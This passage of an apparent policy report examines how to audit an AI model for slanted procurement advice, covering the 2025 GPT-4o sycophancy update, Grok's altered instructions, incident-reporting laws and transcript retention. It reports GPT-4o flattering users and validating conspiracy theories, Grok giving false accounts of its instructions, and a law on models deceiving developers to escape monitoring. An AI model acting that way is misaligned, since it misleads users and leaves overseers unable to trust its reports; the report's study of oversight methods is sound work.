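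In other settings, the advice did more harm than good when people changed their minds. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments of tissue samples by medical experts who recorded an estimate before seeing AI advice. Their estimates crossed the key threshold 67 times after they saw the advice, and 38 of those changes (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Showing visual explanations did not remove the effect.

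Evidence from real work is more reassuring, though the measurements are coarser. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups, and the notes did not differ significantly in five areas, including diagnosis, test ordering and treatment. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The ministry could run the same test on its memos, but it would probably miss a small increase in the number favouring one supplier.

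*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI tools for pretrial and sentencing decisions, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects. Courts may also want AI to influence their decisions. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that checks whether cases meet legal requirements. It reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% for requirements that involve searching many documents.

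*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest of these court experiments, which randomly assigned 1,559 judges, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, to three groups. Of these, 1,197 received JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes, and training in how to use it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took only the general course. Nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs asked for information. In about a fifth, judges asked JudgeGPT to carry out something they had already decided, and in another fifth, judges delegated substantive work, such as assessing the right decision or writing the reasoning.

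The researchers also scored about 4,000 written opinions for language biased against women or in favour of Islam, and found little evidence that JudgeGPT changed either. This doesn't rule out a slant on another subject, such as bail. The judges supplied the opinions themselves as part of the course, so they may have left out those they were less proud of.

The same study shows that AI-text detectors can be a poor measure even of how much people use AI. Judges who received the targeted training sent about 212 more prompts each than the control group, but the increase in the share of their opinions' text that Pangram classified as AI-generated was not statistically significant (p = 0.194).

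### Officials choose when to ask

Measuring influence at the ministry by comparing contests in which officials consulted the assistant with those in which they didn't can show a large effect where none exists. Suppose officials prefer the supplier in half of all contests and never change their minds. If they consult the assistant in 70% of the contests where they prefer the supplier, perhaps to find supporting arguments, and in 50% of the others, the supplier will win about 58% of the contests with a transcript and 38% of those without one. The assistant would appear to raise the supplier's win rate by about 20 points even though it influenced no decisions.

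The Bellingham employee who asked ChatGPT to exclude a vendor had chosen a favourite before drafting the tender. It is unclear how common this is. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants could say before each decision whether they wanted to use the chatbot for it. They asked for it more in tasks where they later found it useful, but not in tasks where it pushed people further towards their leanings. However, these participants had no superior or losing bidder to answer to, and an official who needs to justify a decision has a stronger reason to look for support.

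Transcripts can help because officials often reveal their preferences in the request. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that varying a person's stated preferences and prior beliefs separately can reveal how far an AI's advice responds to the facts, even when nobody can vary the facts. An auditor could replay an official's request without "I'd like the supplier to win" but with the official's beliefs about the supplier's delivery record left in. If the recommendation changes, the assistant was probably following the official's preference. If it stays the same, the official may still have been looking for support, so the auditor also needs to know what the official had chosen before asking.

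### Comparing departments and periods

A staggered introduction provides a better comparison. Suppose the ministry gives the assistant to ten departments in July and to another ten in January, choosing the first ten by lot. An auditor can then compare how the supplier's share of contracts changed between the first and second halves of the year. The figures here are invented:

| Departments | January to June | July to December | Change |
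|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant from July | 48% | 55% | +7 points |
| Assistant from the following January | 46% | 49% | +3 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | 4 points |

The supplier gained three points even where nobody had the assistant, perhaps because it cut its prices. Subtracting that leaves an estimated effect of four points. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, even if they started at different levels. If the ministry had instead given the assistant first to the departments that buy vehicles, just as the supplier launched a better ambulance, the estimate would have wrongly included the gains from the ambulance. The auditor should check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

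If each percentage comes from 5,000 independent contests, the final estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the four-point effect is roughly one to seven points. The true interval is probably wider because contests within a department resemble each other. The design could detect a large effect but not the 0.6-point effect estimated earlier.

The four points measure the effect of having the assistant, which isn't the same as the effect of a slant. If officials had previously undervalued the supplier, an even-handed assistant would also raise its share. Scoring the bids with company names removed would show whether the extra contracts went to better bids.

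Mehmood and colleagues used a version of this method that works when access varies by degree. With i for the district and t for the year, their equation is:

Yᵢₜ = β × (Shareᵢ × Afterₜ) + γᵢ + θₜ + Γ′Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Y is the outcome, such as the number of cases resolved. Share is the proportion of a district's judges who received JudgeGPT and the training early, and After is 1 in 2024 and 0 in earlier years. γ accounts for lasting differences between districts, and θ accounts for changes that affect every district in a given year. X contains other measurements, such as vacancies, Γ contains their weights, and ε is the remaining variation. β is the extra change in the outcome associated with greater access. The ministry could use the same equation, with the share of officials who have the assistant as Share and the supplier's share of contracts as Y.

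In Pakistan, a district where 20% of judges had early access resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than one with none, an increase of 6.3%. If the whole increase came from those judges, each would have resolved about 30% more cases. I would treat the size of the estimate with some caution, because that is a large gain when trained judges logged in to the tool about 56 times on average. Appeals per resolved case did not rise, which suggests that the judges weren't just rushing.

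People with access to an assistant may also not use it. Comparing judges by the access researchers assigned them preserves the benefit of random assignment, which would be lost by comparing keen users with everyone else, because judges who choose to use the assistant often may differ from those who don't. An auditor can then estimate the effect of use by dividing the effect of access by the rate of use. If access raises the supplier's share by four percentage points and officials use the assistant in 80% of contests, the effect in those contests is about five points, provided access changes nothing in the others.

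A model update is harder to study because every department usually switches on the same day. A change in contracts that week could also come from new prices or a new budget. The ministry could let half its departments keep the old version for a few weeks, if the provider still offers it. Both groups would have an assistant, so comparing them would measure the difference between versions. If both versions recommend the supplier equally often on the same requests in the slant tests, a change in their recommendation rate can't explain a jump in its contracts.

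### Using the randomness in the answers

The transcripts may contain a better experiment than any the ministry planned. Because a model chooses its words partly at random, it can recommend the supplier on one run of a close contest and the rival on the next. An auditor could replay each logged request 50 times on the original model and find the ones where it recommends the supplier about half the time. In these contests, chance largely determined which recommendation the official received. The official's own preference can't explain which one it was, because any hint of that preference in the request was present in every run.

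Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the auditor finds 4,000 such contests, split evenly between the two recommendations. The supplier won 60% of the contracts when the assistant recommended it and 40% when the assistant recommended the rival. Recommending the supplier rather than the rival would then raise its win rate by 20 percentage points, with chance variation of only about 1.5 points. Multiplying that by the three-point lean gives 0.6 points, or about 120 contests a year. The auditor would have needed more than a decade to find this effect by comparing contracts alone.

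This works only if the replay matches the live system and the model's answers vary enough. It also measures only the effect of the final recommendation, so it would miss the effect of omitting a fact every time. Officials can spoil the experiment by asking again until they get the answer they want, so the auditor has to use the first answer to each request. The ministry must therefore also keep the chats its officials abandoned.

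## Incident reports and proposals for monitoring after release

An auditor would normally run these tests only after someone suspected the assistant. In two well-known cases of unwanted chatbot influence, both from spring 2025, the suspicion came largely from members of the public who noticed something odd and posted about it.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Complaints soon appeared online. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that the updated model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and validated conspiracy theories. OpenAI completed the release on Friday and spent the weekend monitoring early usage and feedback. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company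 changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

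Before the release, OpenAI's prepared tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to release it because of their reaction. That trial examined real use, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like sycophantic ones.

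OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception and unreliability as a reason to block a release, even when a model's metrics are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. It hadn't announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle".

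Neither account describes a search of stored transcripts or gives the rate of sycophancy before and after the update. OpenAI could have estimated both rates from a modest sample. If the share of sycophantic answers rose from 10% to 15%, the formula used for the ministry shows that about 680 chats from each version would be enough to detect the change, and ChatGPT produces that many almost immediately. OpenAI had plenty of data but did not routinely measure sycophancy before a release.

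Users could notice the change because they remembered how ChatGPT had answered a week earlier. Dai and colleagues add that the problem suited social media because it seemed to affect everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. The ministry's officials, by contrast, may never have used an even-handed version of their assistant, and a screenshot of a slightly generous paragraph about ambulances would not be funny or alarming.

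### Grok's altered instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus … was ‘unauthorized’* (2025) mentions questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Users posted screenshots. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show and asked, "is this true?" Grok's answer was about white farmers.

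Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbots' answers normally vary and these repeatedly made nearly identical points. CNBC reporters reproduced the replies from several accounts, according to NBC News' *Musk's xAI says Grok's 'white genocide' posts resulted from an unauthorized change* (2025). Grok's explanations were unreliable. Its replies to users first included the claim that it "was instructed to address the topic", but by Thursday morning its replies to CNBC denied any such programming.

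Late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change, xAI confirmed that someone had altered Grok's hidden instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI presumably knew the time because it had a record of changes to the instructions. But as VentureBeat noted, it did not name anyone or disclose exactly what had changed. Outsiders had good evidence that a fixed instruction was responsible, but only xAI's account of how it got there.

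Grok answers in public on X, so anyone could read its posts as transcripts, which is how outsiders found the pattern so quickly. But they didn't control the archive, and Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people use the chatbot, sampled 169,137 pairs of prompts and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, but had to exclude any pair in which a post was no longer retrievable. Counting the "white genocide" replies in such a sample would probably give too low a figure.

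People noticed the alteration because it affected answers on every subject. Golbeck thought its author had mistakenly made the response appear far more often than intended. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, the replies would have been on topic and fewer people would have wondered about them. A hidden line that favours one of the ministry's suppliers would also draw less attention, because it would affect answers only when an official asked about that supplier.

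Afterwards, xAI began publishing Grok's hidden instructions on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It also promised to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team on duty around the clock to handle bad answers that its automated systems miss. Publication lets outsiders examine instructions that could tilt many answers slightly, such as "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." However, they have to trust that Grok runs on the published text. Kröger and Barkett's repeated-question test offers a partial check, since a shift in the answers with no published change would be suspicious.

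### What counts as an incident

Most laws on AI incidents require a report only after serious harm, or something close to it. In early December 2026, the main legal duties and public databases were:

| Regime | What it covers | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of law protecting fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | Largely waiting for the high-risk rules, which start in December 2027 |
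| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving the most powerful models | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
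| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor | News reports of actual or potential harm | None | Operating |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents that the public submits | None | Operating |

The EU's rules for high-risk systems are the most detailed. The Act's text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider of such a system to report an incident to the national authority where it occurred. The time limits start when the provider or, where applicable, the institution becomes aware of the incident, so they never start for a slant that nobody notices.

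In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the reporting duty in Article 73, which formally began in August 2026. The duty can have little effect until the high-risk rules start. Even then, systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A court that already uses an assistant to draft notes on bail could be outside the regime for more than three years.

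The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the definition would work and accepts that a system can cause harm indirectly. Its examples are a wrong analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment, and a faulty credit score that leads a lender to refuse a loan. The assistant's advice could therefore still fall within the definition even if an official signed the contract. The final version of the guidance was due in August 2025, but the Commission had still not published it when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in summer 2026.

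The draft's test of causation is harder for gradual influence to meet. The test is whether the harm would have occurred, or would probably have occurred, without the malfunction. Only about 6% of the assistant's 10,600 yearly recommendations of the supplier are due to the lean, so the lean is unlikely to have caused any particular one. Under the earlier assumptions about how officials respond, the lean would account for about 120 of the 10,120 contracts the supplier wins, or just over 1%. No losing bidder could show that it had probably lost a particular contract because of the lean, even if an auditor were sure that the rival had lost about 120 contracts that way.

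The draft also interprets the clause on fundamental rights narrowly, counting a breach only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or a credit system excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A lean of three points doesn't exclude anyone, and a lost contract is hardly serious harm to property. The bail notes come closer to qualifying, because liberty is a fundamental right and a slant could affect many defendants, but someone would still have to measure the slant before it could be reported. The ministry's case has a more basic problem, since procurement isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

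The draft names the functioning of democratic institutions as a collective interest that a "widespread infringement" could harm. But nobody has to report an infringement unless it is also a serious incident, so a model that slants the advice of ministries in several countries might fit the definition and still go unreported.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a separate duty that requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks these providers must assess. A provider might therefore have to study whether its model could manipulate officials, yet have no incident to report if the effect was a slight bias in ordinary advice.

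The American laws have higher thresholds. SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models and covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
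- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act to follow the Californian law closely, though with a shorter deadline. Neither the GPT-4o update nor Grok's behaviour, as the companies described them, would fit SB 53's definition. The Grok case involved tampering with the model's instructions, not its weights. The ministry's slant would fit only in the extreme case where the model was also deceiving its developer.

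Public databases define incidents more broadly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counts harm to communities and breaches of labour or intellectual property law as incidents, even if they aren't serious. It calls an event that could cause harm a "hazard". A slant in procurement might qualify as either, but the OECD's monitor collects cases from news headlines. Entries in the AI Incident Database are also typically news events, according to Dai and colleagues. Grok's behaviour is incident 1072 there, with 22 reports attached. The ministry's slant would probably appear only after a journalist had written about it.

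Incident law can at least preserve evidence. Under Article 73, a provider investigating a reported incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft gives changes to log files as an example of such an alteration. The July 2026 amendments also let the AI Office order companies to keep data and documents. This power mainly covers systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so it might reach a provider's own office assistant but not one that the ministry had built itself. An order also can't recover transcripts that have already been deleted.

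### Who would see what

Several proposals would give outsiders information before anyone reports harm. In an early one, *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argued that governments should connect three kinds of information: which industries use which models, how people use the resulting applications, and what harm follows. The companies that host models would mostly provide the first kind and application developers the second. Governments could request voluntary disclosure or pass a law like the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys.

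One of the suggested statistics is the volume of AI use in each industry. If hosts reported it, the government would see how heavily public administration relied on a single model, which would help establish whether that reliance was heavy enough for Anthropic to reconsider its risk assessment. The figures would show how much advice a ministry was getting, but not which supplier the advice favoured. If the ministry ran a downloadable model on its own computers, no outside host would be able to report even the volume.

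Stein and colleagues also suggest that developers share anonymised chats with users' consent, so that researchers can study sycophancy and over-reliance. They warn that the sample would be biased because users would know they were sharing. At the ministry, the bidders would also have a say, since much of the text comes from their confidential bids. Thorough anonymisation would remove the bidders' names, so researchers could no longer tell which ones the assistant preferred. Replacing each name with a consistent code would preserve the pattern, though someone who knew the market might still identify the bidders.

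Researchers have some access to usage data, but providers mostly set the terms, as in the outside studies run through Anthropic's Clio. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to data from very large online platforms and search engines, and the July 2026 amendments recognise that an AI system can itself qualify as one. Researchers might use this route to look for general tendencies in a popular chatbot, such as a preference for large companies. The route doesn't cover a ministry's private assistant, which has too few users to qualify.

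Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which anyone who uses an AI system or is subject to its decisions can report a bad experience. An administrator collects reports about that one system over time and acts when a pattern emerges. Their model is the American system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. An unusual number of heart inflammation cases after one vaccine justifies an investigation, even though a single case proves little. They knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

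In one of their examples, which resembles the ministry's case, a hospital collects staff reports about an AI tool that drafts notes of medical appointments. Each report includes the tool's text and the history of the user's edits. The hospital might discover that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. The ministry could likewise let officials flag a comparison and attach the transcript, the bids and their own corrections. This would be a good way to collect errors such as invented delivery figures, and it would save the transcript before the provider deleted it.

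Reports alone can't show how common a problem is. Fifty complaints about an assistant could come from a hundred chats or from a million. Dai and colleagues note that posts about therapy and emotional support on Reddit's ChatGPT forum increased after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that nobody could say how widespread such use was without usage data. Stored transcripts provide the total number of chats, so reports and transcripts work best together.

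*Signals in the Noise* (2026), on detecting loss of control over AI, says that AI providers see unusual patterns they have no mandate to investigate, while independent monitors "have the analytical mandate but not the telemetry" (the usage data). It proposes voluntary sharing through groups like those financial firms use to exchange signs of fraud without revealing proprietary data. It also suggests exploring whether internet providers' traffic records, which British law already requires them to keep for a year, could be analysed in anonymised, aggregate form.

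Traffic records would show at most when and how much institutions used AI services. Sharing signs of anomalies would help only if someone recognised them, and a provider would see nothing unusual in polite comparisons of ambulances. A sharing group would suit ministries better than providers, because it could collect the totals from each ministry's own tests, along with the model version.

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for problems as well as report them. Under the European Union's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (2024), they must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from the institutions that use the system. Article 72 is therefore closer than Article 73 to what the ministry needs, but it leaves the analysis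 to the provider. Like Article 73, it also depends on the postponed high-risk rules, and guidance on the required monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists obstacles that all these schemes share, including protecting privacy, building infrastructure to share insights, and working out the effects of AI use from usage data. For example, statistics on how much the ministry uses AI are fairly easy to collect, but they would look the same whether or not the assistant favoured a supplier.

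### Sampling without waiting for a complaint

Reporting schemes depend on someone noticing the problem, and better forms and shorter deadlines can't change that. At the ministry, the people with the strongest motive to complain are losing bidders, who never see the assistant's advice. Suppose they complain about 1% of their losses anyway. If the lean shifts 120 contracts a year, the rival will lose about 10,120 contests and the supplier 9,880. The ministry would receive about 101 complaints from the rival and 99 from the supplier, a difference far too small to notice.

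The alternative is to examine a random sample of transcripts on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. Tax authorities audit some returns at random for a similar reason, since checking only suspicious returns mostly finds the kinds of evasion they already know about.

The ministry could draw 430 logged comparisons each quarter, about 9% of the total, and run the name-swap test on them. Under the earlier assumptions, this would detect the lean 80% of the time. If the assistant were even-handed, a single test would raise a false alarm in one of every 20 quarters, so the auditor should repeat any positive result on a fresh sample of the same size. Requiring both tests to be positive reduces false alarms to about one in 400 quarters. Both tests would detect a real lean in 64% of quarters, and the chance of catching it at least once in a year would be about 98%.

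These figures are for one question, and testing all 150 suppliers every quarter would multiply the false alarms. The ministry could instead keep two or three standing questions, such as whether the assistant favours the current supplier over a challenger, and rotate the rest. Auditors should also read some of the sampled chats in full to look for problems nobody thought to test. If they read 300 at random and find no invented figures, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chats contain any, assuming they would recognise one. Reading would catch errors like ChatGPT's account of the 29 comments in Everett, but it won't reveal the lean.

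The two cases from 2025 suggest how sampling could fail. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update sampled real use but failed to reveal the problem because it measured approval. A ministry that sampled its chats and asked officials whether the answers were helpful would probably make the same mistake. The alteration to Grok would have been obvious in a sample of 50 replies. But if it had affected only questions about South Africa, and these were one in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one affected reply. Auditors therefore need to take extra samples from the subjects where influence would matter most, such as large contracts or close contests.

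Neither the officials nor the provider should choose the sample, since both have an interest in the result. An internal audit office could draw it at random from the complete log and have an outside body check the draw. Tests should take place at each model release as well as every quarter, because a provider may withdraw the old version before the next quarterly test.

The current rules would not require the ministry to send the result to anyone. An auditor who confirmed the slant would have a rate, a margin of error and perhaps a likely cause, but no identifiable victim and no single event with a date. Incident laws could cover such a finding by requiring a report when a confirmed slant above a set size affects public decisions, with the deadline running from the second positive test. Legislators would have to choose that size carefully, because the ministry would need roughly nine times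 as many cases to test for a slant of one point in 100 as for one of three points, and a smaller institution might never have enough.

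## What keeping transcripts costs and what it buys

The ministry must store its transcripts for quarterly tests, and people other than auditors may want to read them. In a copyright lawsuit in New York, newspapers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations, mostly from people who had nothing to do with the case.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other news publishers brought similar claims. The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the evidence for that was in users' chats.

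In January 2025, the news plaintiffs asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who oversees the exchange of evidence in the case, refused a blanket order but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order made no exception for deletions that users requested or that privacy laws might require.

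OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add little. Wang rejected this argument three days later in a second *Order*, because the deleted chats might differ from the others. She had earlier imagined a user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. In a June objection filed with District Judge Sidney Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Stein upheld the order on 26 June, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he, too, thought some users might delete chats to hide infringement.

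Selective deletion would be just as damaging at the ministry. If the assistant recommends the supplier in 10,600 of 20,000 comparisons, someone could hide the lean by deleting 1,200 of those recommendations, or 6% of the log, which would leave an even split of 9,400 to 9,400.

Wang had promised that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the court's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). For more than four months, users who deleted a chat could not rely on OpenAI to erase it. After that date, OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked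 to about 90 web domains, most of them news sites.

By then, the two sides were fighting over a sample of older chats. The plaintiffs had first sought 1.4 billion logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and later asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, randomly selected from logs dated December 2022 to November 2024, and the plaintiffs accepted this as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details.

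OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, told users that the company would fight any attempt to make their conversations public. In Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson replied that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", because OpenAI itself had anonymised the chats and a protective order restricted their use. In a letter to the court, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy argument a pretext for withholding evidence.

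Stein upheld the production orders on 5 January 2026. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he found that Wang had given privacy enough weight in light of the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a critical commentary, objects that supposedly anonymous records can often be linked back to individuals. In a well-known example from 2006, AOL published search logs with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. Anyone could read AOL's logs, though, while the protective order limits who can examine the ChatGPT sample.

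Removing details also makes transcripts less useful as evidence. OpenAI's first version of the sample, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per chat, and Wang called it "unusable". MediaPost's *Publishers Ask Judge To Sanction OpenAI* reports that the plaintiffs complained that OpenAI had even redacted the addresses of their web pages. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The ministry's transcripts would lose their value in the same way without the suppliers' names.

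In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish the company by barring it from relying on the sample of chats and by telling the jury that the logs would have shown systematic copying. They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of chats or compressed them into an unsearchable form, replaced about 10% of the chats chosen for the sample, and concealed for two years that it had tools for searching its logs.

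OpenAI called these allegations "blatantly false" in a statement reported in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). Its formal reply in August accused the plaintiffs of trying to avoid having to prove their case, according to *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026). The motion still appears to be pending. As of 2 November, the court also had not decided whether training on the articles was lawful, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

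Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) noted that the 20 million chats came only from consumer accounts. OpenAI said it did not control its enterprise customers' logs. This gives institutions only limited protection, because a litigant can demand a ministry's log from the ministry, especially when the customer stores the logs. Other providers face similar demands. In a November 2025 letter, OpenAI noted that Anthropic had offered 5 million pairs of prompts and answers in a lawsuit by music publishers.

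Customers have reason to respond by storing less. The software developer Simon Willison expected some of OpenAI's paying customers to move to providers whose deletion promises the court order didn't affect. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) reported that organisations were adopting zero data retention. If a ministry does this without keeping its own log, there will be no transcripts for anyone to demand or audit.

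### Leaks, privilege and data protection

Stored transcripts can also leak without a court order. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats and secret access keys. At the ministry, the most valuable contents would be bidders' confidential prices. A leak before the award could let a rival undercut a bid, while one three years later would do less damage. Personal details in citizens' letters may stay sensitive for life.

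Lawyers also worry that stored chats may not be privileged, so a client may be unable to withhold them from an opponent. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could use defence documents that the defendant had prepared with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's consumer terms did not promise confidentiality, and that the defendant's lawyers had not directed the work. That month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT material of a plaintiff who had no lawyer, as preparation for litigation.

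These rulings concern individuals who used consumer tools. A ministry lawyer who uses an assistant under a confidential contract probably has a stronger claim to privilege, but the ministry could weaken it by opening the lawyer's chats to outside auditors. The ministry could instead store its legal department's transcripts separately and let auditors test the same model on procurement requests, but the auditors would then miss any slant that appeared only in legal advice.

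European data-protection law limits storage more directly. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. It sets no general time limit. A ministry that runs quarterly tests on procurement chats can explain keeping them for a year, but it probably can't explain keeping every chat indefinitely in case it proves useful. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made a similar point about OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, arguing that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data.

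### Officials who know someone is recording

A log of the assistant's advice also records how each official works. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines how such records affect organisations, using a survey of 100 people in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. The title adapts a 1990s term for reorganising work so that computers can track it. Accountability capture happens when an organisation changes its work to produce records for oversight, and those changes have effects of their own.

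Most respondents (74%) said their organisations used the records to monitor or improve the system itself. 47% said the records were used to monitor or improve staff performance, and only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. Only 18% were concerned about reuse of the data. An institution that keeps records to check its AI system can therefore easily end up using them to check its employees.

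The record-keeper also has an advantage in any later dispute, because it usually decides what to record. Suppose the ministry saves every official's prompts but not the vendor's changes to the hidden instructions. An auditor who finds a slant would then have plenty of evidence about the officials and almost none about the vendor, and could easily blame the wrong people.

Of the 100 respondents, 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. But 58 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the change was positive, for example because staff took more care over documentation. The respondents came from an online recruitment platform, mostly had no more than five years' experience and described many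 kinds of systems, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a ministry might see.

The box proposed earlier, where officials would record their preferred bid before opening the assistant, could have the same effect. An official who expects a manager to compare the two choices may tick the safer option, or may ask the assistant on a private phone first, in which case the recorded choice would already reflect the assistant's influence. Even a private account may not avoid the record, since OpenAI had to hand over chats from consumer accounts.

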